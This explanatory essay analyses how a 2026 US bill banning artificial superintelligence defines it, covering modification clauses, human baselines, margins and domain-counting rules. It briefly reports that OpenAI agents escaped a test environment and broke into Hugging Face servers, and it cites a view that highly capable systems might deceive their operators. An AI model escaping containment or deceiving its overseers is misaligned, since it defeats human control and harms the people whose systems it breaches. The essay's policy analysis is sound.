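# Defining artificial superintelligence for a legal ban: capability thresholds across many domains, and models that can easily be modified to exceed them

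## What a ban on superintelligence has to define

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the United States Congress, would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI). ASI is broadly AI that exceeds human abilities across many or nearly all kinds of mental work. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

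The sponsors fear that people will lose control of superintelligent systems, and some people who build AI share that fear. A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). President Donald Trump opposes limits of this kind, and other opponents argue that China would carry on while the United States stopped. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' worry, declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

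Earlier, in March 2026, Sanders proposed a moratorium on AI data centers, which his office laid out in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). Data centers are much easier to define than superintelligence, because an inspector can visit a site and see whether anyone is building one. Superintelligence has no such visible form, so a law against it has to describe it by what it can do, and someone then has to decide whether a given system fits that description.

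### The definition of 3 September

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary released with the September announcement, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it already "exhibits" a certain level of ability or "can easily be modified to exhibit" it. To reach that level, the system has to "match or exceed" what the summary calls "human cognitive performance and capabilities", and do so in "a broad range of domains or tasks". A system also qualifies, whatever its other abilities, if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

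Each phrase does separate work. "Exhibits" is the plainest: the system performs at the required level, and someone can watch it do so in use or in a test. Even here there is a gap between what a system has done so far and what it would do for a tester who tried harder. (Testers call the effort to close that gap elicitation.)

"Can easily be modified to exhibit" extends the definition to systems that fall short of the level today but would reach it after an easy change. The summary sets no limit on the money, time, computing power or skill the change may take. It also does not specify who must find the change easy, and a change that takes a leading laboratory an afternoon may be beyond a university department.

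Under "match or exceed," a system needs only to equal human performance. "Human cognitive performance" does not specify which humans. An average adult, a working professional, the best living expert and a company of ten thousand people would give four very different thresholds. "A broad range of domains or tasks" does not specify how many domains or tasks, or which ones. Counting by tasks may also give a different result from counting by domains, since a single domain such as law contains thousands of tasks, from checking a citation to arguing an appeal.

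The disempowerment clause omits the comparison with humans. A system could meet it while being poor at most of what people do, if it were good enough at the few things needed to take power.

### What there is to modify

Understanding the modification clause requires knowing roughly what an AI system consists of. Its main part is a model, a very large mathematical function. A language model takes in text as a string of numbers and uses a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each token (fragment of text) that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

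A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it applies to its input at each step. They start out random. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, over an enormous quantity of text. Nearly everything the model can do is in the finished weights, which are stored as a file. That file can be very large. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to the announcement quoted in *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026).

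Post-training is any further training of a model after this first long run. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights by training it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

A scaffold, or harness, is ordinary software around a model that gives it tools such as a web browser or a way to run code, keeps notes for it, breaks long jobs into steps and has it try again after a failure. Without changing its weights, a scaffold lets a model that could otherwise only answer the text in front of it work on a project for hours.

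People can modify an AI system in at least two ways: by altering its weights or by building scaffolds around it. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model, it controls who may alter them, although customers can still build scaffolds. Once a company has released the weights, anyone with enough computing power can do either, and the company cannot undo the release. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos unveiled an open-weight model of this kind, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 and invited people to fine-tune and modify it. Under the September summary, Ergo's legal position would depend on what others could easily modify it to do, as well as on what it could do on the day it came out.

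The summary also uses the word "system" where an engineer might have written "model". A model inside a scaffold is naturally called a system, so someone who puts an unaltered model into a better scaffold has arguably modified an old system, or perhaps built a new one. The definition would cover the result either way if it reached the human level. But if adding the scaffold counts as modification, the model could already "easily be modified" when it was made, and its developers may have broken the law before anyone wrote the scaffold.

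### The wording at introduction

When the sponsors introduced the bill three weeks later, their press release gave a shorter definition in different words. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the release, and the Orlando Advocate reprinted it. The table compares the definition's exact wording with that of the earlier summary.

| Summary of 3 September 2026 | Press release of 23 September 2026 |
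|---|---|
| "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" | (nothing corresponding) |
| "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| "human cognitive performance and capabilities" | "human cognitive performance and capabilities" |
| "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | "across most domains" |
| "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity" |
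| "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | "including by overthrowing the federal government" |

To write the change to the first half in symbols, let p(S, d) be the performance of system S in domain d, let h(d) be the human performance chosen for comparison, and let E(S) be the set containing S and every system that an easy modification of S can produce.

- 3 September: the ban covers S if some system S′ in E(S) has p(S′, d) ≥ h(d) for a broad range of domains d.
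- 23 September: the ban covers S if p(S, d) > h(d) for most domains d.

The first half of the September press release seems to cover a smaller set of systems than the summary, all of which the summary also covered. The later wording applies only to the system as it stands, a tie no longer suffices, and "most" is on a natural reading harder to satisfy than "a broad range". Only the earlier wording covers a system that exactly matches accountants, programmers, translators and everyone else who does mental work. The same is true of a system that is just below the human level in most fields and would pass it after a week of cheap fine-tuning. A system that beats people at a long list of office and laboratory work but trails them in most domains is a less certain case, though the earlier wording could well cover it. It is hard to construct a system that only the later wording would cover.

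It is unconfirmed whether the bill itself, S. 5493, kept the modification clause. The press release is a poor guide because it evidently shortens the bill's text, so it could have left the clause out. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), which paraphrases the bill for The Next Web, has "most domains or tasks" where the release has only "domains". It also refers to a system able to "plan and carry out" the disempowerment of humanity. The Associated Press report includes that qualification too, but the release omits it.

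Stan's paraphrase also contains no modification clause, and it is better evidence because she was describing the bill's text. But reporters also leave things out. The Associated Press, which had the bill before anyone else, reduced the first half of the definition to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", without mentioning domains. On balance, the accounts suggest that the bill lacks the clause, or at least has none prominent enough for a reporter to notice. Only the definitions section of S. 5493 can settle the question. Until someone has checked it, the safe course is to attribute the clause only to the summary of 3 September.

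The sponsors' materials were inconsistent from the beginning about whether the ban covers systems that only match human intelligence. The summary included such systems, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on the same day, described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", which excludes them.

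Without a modification clause, a developer could stop a model just short of the threshold, sell it, and leave the last step to customers. But such a clause makes a system's legality depend on a prediction about changes nobody has made yet. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the introduced bill covers some systems below the threshold in a different way, by also banning any system with a listed "precursor" trait that "could lead to" superintelligence.

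### AGI and superintelligence

Writers on AI usually place superintelligence one step above artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines AGI as about as capable as humans across a wide range of domains, and superintelligence as far more capable than humans. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses a stricter definition, under which a system must exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains.

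By this usage, the summary of 3 September sets the bar for superintelligence where most people set it for AGI, because it includes systems that match humans across a broad range of domains without surpassing them. S. 2604, a Senate bill of July 2025 on AGI and national defense, defines AGI in nearly the same way. It covers systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The word "potential" has some of the same effect as a modification clause. S. 2604 would have the government study AGI and prepare for it, whereas a definition with about the same threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill would determine what nobody may build.

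OpenAI released its model Astra on the Thursday of the announcement, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right in the usual sense of the term, the sponsors' summary, read literally, would permanently ban Astra. The later wording, with "exceeds" and "most domains", sets a higher threshold that is closer to what other people mean by superintelligence, but still well below the level of the best human in nearly every domain.

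Ordinary usage will not clarify a vague statute, because the word "superintelligence" is losing what fixed meaning it had. In the week the bill was introduced, Trump announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", saying that "artificial" makes it sound fake. Under that usage, the term would cover even simple AI such as spam filters.

### What follows if a system is covered

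The bill would pause work on advanced AI systems, defined by the amount of computing used to train them, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its rules ready. Companies could then apply for a charter to proceed. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, with no charter available, and the department would supervise the destruction of any system that met the definition.

A company that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as a legal action that cancels a company's charter and permanently dissolves it. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill as introduced would also prohibit acquiring and distributing the banned systems, according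 to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), and assets and intellectual property connected with a violation could be forfeited to the government.

The prison terms apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in American criminal law roughly means knowing of a substantial risk and going ahead anyway. A vague definition therefore increases the legal risk to the people it governs. An executive whose own tests put a model near the human level in many fields knows that the model may be banned, and cannot easily argue later that the definition was unclear. Under a modification clause, the executive would also have to consider what outsiders might do to the model after its release.

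A definition can also fail by setting the bar too high, or by depending on tests that nobody can run until the system exists. The department would then act only after the system had been built, ordering the destruction of something that the sponsors believe people may be unable to control.

### Status of the bill

Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, are in committee (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2026). They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders, who declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December, plans to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026).

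The bill's prospects have changed somewhat since September, when the Associated Press reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but they have not settled on this bill, and Trump can still veto whatever they pass. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" directed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He told an interviewer that it might attract some Republicans.

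Reintroduction lets the drafters rewrite the definition, and they may take words from either September version or from neither. The companies have also begun to propose language. On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", in a statement that Phillips quotes. They want a limit that changes over time, whereas Sanders and Casar want a fixed one, but both approaches require a way to measure human ability.

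## Matching or exceeding humans: which humans, and by how much

Neither September wording specifies which humans a system should be compared with, so h(d), the human performance used for comparison, is undefined. Whoever applies the definition has to choose it, then decide by how much a system must exceed it. Sanders' remarks suggest different standards. He told the Associated Press that he feared a superintelligence that becomes "smarter than human beings", as the Los Angeles Times reported, and a system that outperforms a typical person might fit that description. On X he described "an artificial mind smarter than any human", according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026), which sets the threshold at the smartest person alive.

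### Which humans

The lowest plausible baseline is the average adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school diploma. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. The people and the AI system do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the system's result for each faculty is the percentage of people it beats.

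The average adult is a suitable benchmark for general faculties like memory, but a poor one for the domains a lawyer or regulator would probably list, such as medicine or tax. The average adult cannot read an X-ray, so h(d) for radiology is close to zero, and a barely competent system would pass the threshold.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. It would measure English writing, for example, against people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th. Only a system that outperforms everyone is "Superhuman". Someone still has to decide who counts as skilled, and that choice affects the threshold, because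 the median radiologist reads X-rays much better than the median doctor.

A higher baseline is the best living expert, but "smarter than any human" could then be tested by comparing the system with one person at a time or with the best person in each field. For example, a system might score 90 out of 100 in law, medicine and physics, while a top lawyer, a top doctor and a top physicist each score 100 in their own field and 50 in the other two. The system beats each of them in two fields out of three, and so "across most domains", but it doesn't beat the best human in any field. A court would find that it qualified under the first test but not the second.

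The best expert is also hard to identify. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to beat the highest scorer in their sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also depends on how many people take the test. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 people will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A percentile does not rise with sample size, so a regulator could enforce "the 99th percentile of practitioners" much more easily than "the best practitioner".

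The highest baseline in the literature is a large organisation. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, reserve the term ASI for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform this group in perhaps a tenth of the time.

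They fix the year because people become more capable as their tools improve. A lawyer with a good AI assistant is harder to beat than the same lawyer alone, so if h(d) includes such tools, each new AI model raises the threshold for the next one. In the extreme case, no system could ever surpass humans, since humans could build a superintelligence and use it to do the task. To prevent this, a permanent ban needs either a fixed date for the tools or a rule that the people in the comparison work unaided.

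### One score, two verdicts

Whether an AI system matches humans can depend heavily on which humans set the baseline. One example is ARC-AGI-2, a test published in 2025 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge. When the foundation tried them on several hundred members of the public, the average score was 60%, but every puzzle was solved by at least two people.

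Suppose a system scores 80% on a test where the average adult scores 60% and the best expert scores 95%. The system exceeds the average adult by 20 points and trails the best expert by 15. Changing "match" to "exceed" would not affect whether it meets either standard.

The 95% is an assumption, because the foundation's figures do not reveal how well the best individual would do on the whole set. It is tempting to read "at least two people solved every puzzle" as a human score of 100%, but a group can achieve that without any outstanding members. Suppose ten people try each puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that fewer than two succeed is

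0.4^10 + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4^9 ≈ 0.0017,

or about one puzzle in 600. Ten average solvers would therefore cover nearly the whole test between them. (Real puzzles differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be somewhat worse.) The 100% describes a group of people whose correct answers someone has picked out afterwards, which makes it closer to the organisational baseline than to the best expert. A law that took it as "human performance" would set a much higher bar than one that used the 60%, and both numbers come from the same test-takers.

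### How large a margin

The choice between "match or exceed" and "exceed" matters more than it seems because test scores are noisy. If scores were exact, the two terms would differ only in a tie, and ties are rare.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a preprint that ranks AI systems on a ladder up to superintelligence, puts a number on the margin. It compares an AI agent with a group of experts on a family of tasks and divides the agent's average lead by the standard error of that lead:

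m = (q_A − q_H) / σ, where σ = s / √n.

Here q_A and q_H are the average scores of the agent and the experts, s measures how much the gap between their scores varies from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. The agent counts as superhuman on that family of tasks if m reaches a chosen level, for example 2 (roughly 95% confidence).

This rule shows whether a lead is real but is a poor guide to its size. If s is 20 points and the test has 100 tasks, then σ is 2 points and the agent needs a lead of 4 points. With 10,000 tasks, σ falls to 0.2 and a lead of 0.4 points is enough, so a regulator could make a system with a small lead count as "superhuman" by adding tasks to the test.

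The same arithmetic applies to the choice between "match" and "exceed". Suppose the law treats a system as matching humans unless a test clearly shows it to be worse. A system that trails by 3 points then matches humans on the 100-task test, where m is −1.5, but not on the 10,000-task test, where m is −15. If the law instead says "exceed" and requires clear evidence of a lead, a short test favours the developer. On this reading, the choice of word determines who bears the risk of an imprecise test, which may be the largest practical difference between the two.

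### The main definitions side by side

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic definition of such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He chose this threshold because designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better ones, which could design better ones again. But this argument requires only that the machine surpass people at designing machines, so the cycle could begin with a system that falls well short of Good's definition.

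The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the word "superintelligence", defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The later definition drops the comparison with the best human brains but still requires a large margin. The bill's phrase "human cognitive performance" is close to the 2014 wording, but without "greatly".

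The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. The letter describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

Definitions of AGI set lower thresholds. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as an AI that can "match or exceed" the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

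| Definition | Term | Human baseline | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | ultraintelligent machine | any person, however clever | far surpass |
| Bostrom, 1998 | superintelligence | the best human brains | much smarter |
| Bostrom, 2014 | superintelligence | "humans" | greatly exceed |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | AGI | "humans" | outperform |
| Morris and colleagues | Competent AGI | 50th percentile of skilled adults | match |
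| Morris and colleagues | ASI | all humans | outperform |
| *A Definition of AGI* | AGI | a well-educated adult | match or exceed |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | superintelligence | all humans | significantly outperform |
| Genewein and colleagues | AGI | the median human | roughly match |
| Genewein and colleagues | ASI | large groups of experts | exceed, and much faster |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | ASI | "human" | match or exceed |
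| Press release, 23 September 2026 | ASI | "human" | exceed |

Every definition of superintelligence in the table except the bill's has an exceptional baseline, a wide margin or both. The bill's two wordings have neither, and their baseline and margin resemble those in the definitions of AGI. The summary uses "match or exceed", as does *A Definition of AGI*. The later wording requires a system to exceed humans across most domains, much as OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at most valuable work.

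A definition that refers only to "humans" can also be read as setting a high bar. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition at their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, although OpenAI's charter mentions no percentile. Someone who read the bill the same way would apply a much stricter test than someone who had the average adult in mind.

### The objection that "match" bans AGI

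The comparison supports an objection to the summary of 3 September, which is that it would ban AGI under the name of superintelligence. In steps:

1. A system that matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks is AGI.
2. AGI falls short of superintelligence.
3. The summary covers every system that matches humans across a broad range of tasks.
4. A ban that rests on the dangers of superintelligence should cover only superintelligence.
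5. So the summary covers systems that it should leave alone.

Usage mostly supports calling a system AGI if it matches humans. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, quotes a 1997 definition under which AGI systems "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". An earlier version of the annual defense act defined AGI as S. 2604 does, but Lawfare notes that the enacted text does not define the term.

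This objection assumes an ordinary baseline. If h(d) is instead the level of the best expert in each field, no human has ever matched it across a broad range of fields. A machine that did would be a first-rate surgeon, lawyer, chemist and programmer at once. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at expert level across many tasks, but above it in none, would "arguably" be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. The objection therefore fails at its first steps if the baseline is high. The summary does not specify a high baseline, so the sponsors cannot use this answer unless they add one.

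*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further and denies any gap between AGI and superintelligence. It argues that people have only some of the abilities that a truly general intelligence would have, so any AGI must already be far beyond us. But this depends on an unusually strong meaning of "general". The paper also suggests that the AI of 2020 was already smarter than any human, as measured by average performance over all possible problems. A measure with that result is of little use for deciding what to forbid.

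A better reason to doubt the gap is that AI abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because current models are far ahead of people in some respects and behind in others. A system is unlikely to match humans exactly at everything. A "match" rule would catch systems whose weaker abilities have just reached the human level, and by then their stronger abilities may be well past it. This narrows the difference between the two kinds of system but doesn't eliminate it, since a model can be excellent at arithmetic and translation without being able to outwit anyone.

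The third step is a plain reading of the text and looks secure. The press release deletes "match", but this does not fully answer the objection. The definition would still cover a system slightly better than the average adult in most fields, and many people would call that AGI too.

### Whether matching is enough for the danger

The sponsors have most reason to reject the remaining step, that the ban should cover only superintelligence. One reply is that software with human ability has advantages that humans lack. Genewein and colleagues point out that a computer can run a program faster, copy it perfectly along with everything it has learned, and pause or restart it. The copies can also share what they learn. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues for stopping before AGI, asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know combined into one tireless worker who costs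 less than the minimum wage.

*Human ≠ AGI* lists Bostrom's three categories of superintelligence: speed (like a human, only faster), collective (like a group of humans) and quality (able to do what humans cannot). A system that only matches humans could become a speed superintelligence with better hardware, or a collective one with more copies, without improving in quality.

If the organisation that Genewein and colleagues imagine had 20,000 experts, they would put in 200,000 person-years over ten years. An ASI should do the same work in about one year. People work about 2,000 hours a year, while a computer can run for all 8,760, so software that matched an expert hour for hour would need around 46,000 copies to finish in that time, or 4,600 at ten times human speed. Either number is plausible for a company with large data centers.

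But the calculation treats the copies' thinking as if it simply added up. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of copies will finish it in less than a tenth of the original time. Faster copies help with that, but they can't speed up a cell culture or a clinical trial. Identical copies also tend to share the same blind spots, unlike 20,000 different people. The baseline matters here too, since 46,000 copies of a good mathematician might well settle a hard conjecture that 46,000 copies of an average adult probably would not.

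In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, the attack was nowhere near as disastrous as the scenarios in Bostrom's book. The attack is evidence that many agents together can do surprising things, but only weak evidence that many agents with ordinary human abilities could take control of a country.

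Morris and colleagues expect many existential risks to emerge at the Exceptional and ASI levels, because a system that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them. Below the Expert level, they think the risks come mostly from what people do with AI. This is an untested opinion from 2023, and their levels do not account for the number of copies. Still, it suggests drawing a line somewhere below superintelligence and well above the average adult. The reply from speed and copies is convincing if "match" means matching leading professionals, but much less so if it means matching survey respondents.

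### Whether a ban has to apply early

The other reply is that a human-level system may be harmless in itself, but a ban meant to apply before an uncontrollable system exists has to set its threshold some margin below the dangerous level. The margin is needed because tests can miss abilities and a single training run may make a model much more capable.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't specify how long that distance should be, and nobody can currently calculate it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power (hardware, spending and better algorithms combined) grows about tenfold a year, but they do not know how that translates into ability. There could be many years between AGI and superintelligence if each step requires ever more computing, or very few if AI systems speed up AI research. A legislator who expects slow progress will therefore find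 a line at the human level needlessly early, while one who expects fast progress may find it too late.

This reply also requires the sponsors to defend forbidding human-level systems as a precaution, which would give up what might be a great deal of useful work. *Keep the Future Human* accepts this loss openly, since it argues for preventing AGI as well as superintelligence. Sanders instead asks the public to support a ban on a mind "smarter than any human". If the summary's wording is meant as a safety margin, its supporters would do better to say so, and to explain why the bill's pause and licensing system for advanced AI would not be enough of a margin by itself.

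### Speed, cost and number of copies

Speed and copying do not fit easily under "cognitive performance", though a drafter might want to count them if they are what make a human-level system dangerous. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties. They regard it as partly cognitive, because a good strategy or relevant knowledge helps solve a problem sooner, but it also depends on the hardware and the network. They would still measure it, but separately, because a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

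If a statute counts speed, the same model could be lawful on slow chips and banned on fast ones, and a data center's operator could commit an offence by upgrading its equipment. But if the statute ignores speed, a system that does a year of a mathematician's work overnight would count only as matching the mathematician.

The number of copies is harder still, because many copies together can solve problems that one copy usually fails to solve. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of its attempts, and a program can check its answers. After 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The model would therefore seem hopeless at these problems to a tester who allows one attempt, but excellent to one who allows 300. A person could also try 300 times, but would need far longer. Extra attempts help much less when no program can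 check the answers, as with legal advice or a business plan, because someone still has to pick out the good one.

It is also unclear how many instances of a system to compare with how many people. Genewein and colleagues note that one ASI might consist of millions of instances running at once. Comparing all of them with one person seems unfair to the person, but comparing only one instance ignores how people would actually use the system. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by using a large organisation as the baseline. A law that did the same would set a far higher bar than either September wording does.

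A drafter could instead give the system the same working hours and budget as the people it is compared with. The *Kardashev-Style Scale* similarly tests agents and experts under identical price caps. But Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Under a fixed dollar cap, a system that was lawful when its developers built it could therefore become illegal a few years later, even if nobody had changed it. Without a cap, a system would count as matching a human accountant even if each tax return cost a million dollars to prepare.

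## How many domains, and how they are counted

A system will reach an agreed human baseline in some domains and miss it in others, so a definition also needs a breadth rule that sets how many domains are enough. The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September uses "a broad range of domains or tasks", and the press release of 23 September uses "most domains". Stricter definitions, such as Bostrom's from 2014, use "virtually all".

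"Most" and "virtually all" are proportions, so nobody can apply them without a complete list of domains. A court could find "a broad range" without such a list, just by looking at how varied a system's abilities are. Similarly, someone who spoke twenty of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages, from a dozen unrelated families, would know a broad range of languages but nowhere near most. But it is harder to predict how a court would apply the phrase. With ten domains, "most" means at least six and "virtually all" presumably means nine or ten, while "a broad range" might mean seven, or four that are different enough from one another.

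Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill to set up a federal AI testing program, refers in its opening statement to human-level capabilities "in virtually all domains". Its definition of superintelligence, as paraphrased in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, requires only "most domains", but the system must also be able to operate on its own for long periods and potentially modify itself to get around human control. These extra conditions make the looser breadth requirement matter less, because an AI office assistant that was good at most things would not meet them.

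### Domains or tasks

The word "or" in the summary seems to let either a count of tasks or a count of domains suffice, and the two can give very different results. Suppose a list contains 1,000 programming tasks and ten tasks in each of nine other domains. A model that can do all the programming tasks and no others passes 1,000 of the 1,090 tasks, or 92%, but only one of the ten domains. The number of tasks also depends on how the drafter divides them. "Prepare a tax return" can be one task or fifty, one for each state.

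*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites an older survey in which experts gave 2047 as the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. A job is mostly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that forecasts depend heavily on whether people are thinking of tasks or jobs. Deleting "or tasks", as the press release does, avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide what a domain is.

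### The breadth rule in symbols

Let each domain d have a weight w(d), with the weights adding up to 1. Let r(d) be the system's score as a percentage of the human level, so r(d) = 100 × p(S, d) / h(d), and a system that exactly matches people scores 100. There are three simple ways to combine the scores:

- Count: add up the weights of all domains where r(d) is at least 100. The system qualifies if the total is more than 0.5 (for "most") or some higher figure (for "virtually all").
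- Average: multiply each r(d) by its weight and add up the results. The system qualifies if the sum is at least 100.
- Minimum: the system qualifies only if r(d) is at least 100 in every domain.

A hypothetical system scores 110 in six of ten equally weighted domains and 30 in the other four. It passes a test that requires it to exceed the threshold in most domains. It fails if the test uses its average score, which is (6 × 110 + 4 × 30) / 10 = 78, or its lowest score, which is 30.

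Now suppose that four of the six domains the system passed were arithmetic, algebra, geometry and statistics, and the drafter merges them into "mathematics". The same system now passes only three of seven domains and no longer meets "most". The result changes because weighting the seven domains equally cuts the share of mathematics from four-tenths to one-seventh. If mathematics had kept its four-tenths share, the system would still meet "most". Equal weights therefore favor whichever field the drafter has divided most finely.

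Each way of combining scores also fails in extreme cases. A count ignores margins, so a system that scores 101 in six domains and zero in four meets "most", while one that scores 1,000 in five and 99 in five does not, although the second is surely more formidable. An average lets a very high score in one domain offset failure in all the others. A machine that scores 1,000 in one domain and zero in nine averages 100, so a fast enough calculator could qualify as superintelligent on arithmetic alone.

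Capping every score at 100 prevents a calculator from qualifying on arithmetic alone. But a capped average can reach 100 only if every domain does, so a pass mark of 100 makes it the same as the minimum rule. A lower pass mark would make the two rules different, but the drafter would have to justify that number as well. An average also gives ten points in chemistry the same weight as ten points in persuasion.

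### Ten domains from psychology

The most developed attempt to settle which domains to count is *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors. It takes its domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists built the theory over more than a century by giving people many tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory.

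Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. Each domain's points are split among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning, and one for adapting to unstated rules. The paper scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

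| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores more than half the total points but has full marks in only two domains, so it falls far short of "most" domains if passing requires full marks. But the count depends heavily on the pass mark. GPT-5 would pass in five domains if the pass mark were six points out of ten, and in eight if it were four.

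These scores are old by the standards of the field, and in August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still showed only these two models. Others could score newer models, since the paper describes tasks that anyone can set and grade by hand, though it acknowledges that different graders may reach different totals. This is acceptable in research, but a prosecutor would struggle if two competent graders disagreed about whether a company had committed a crime.

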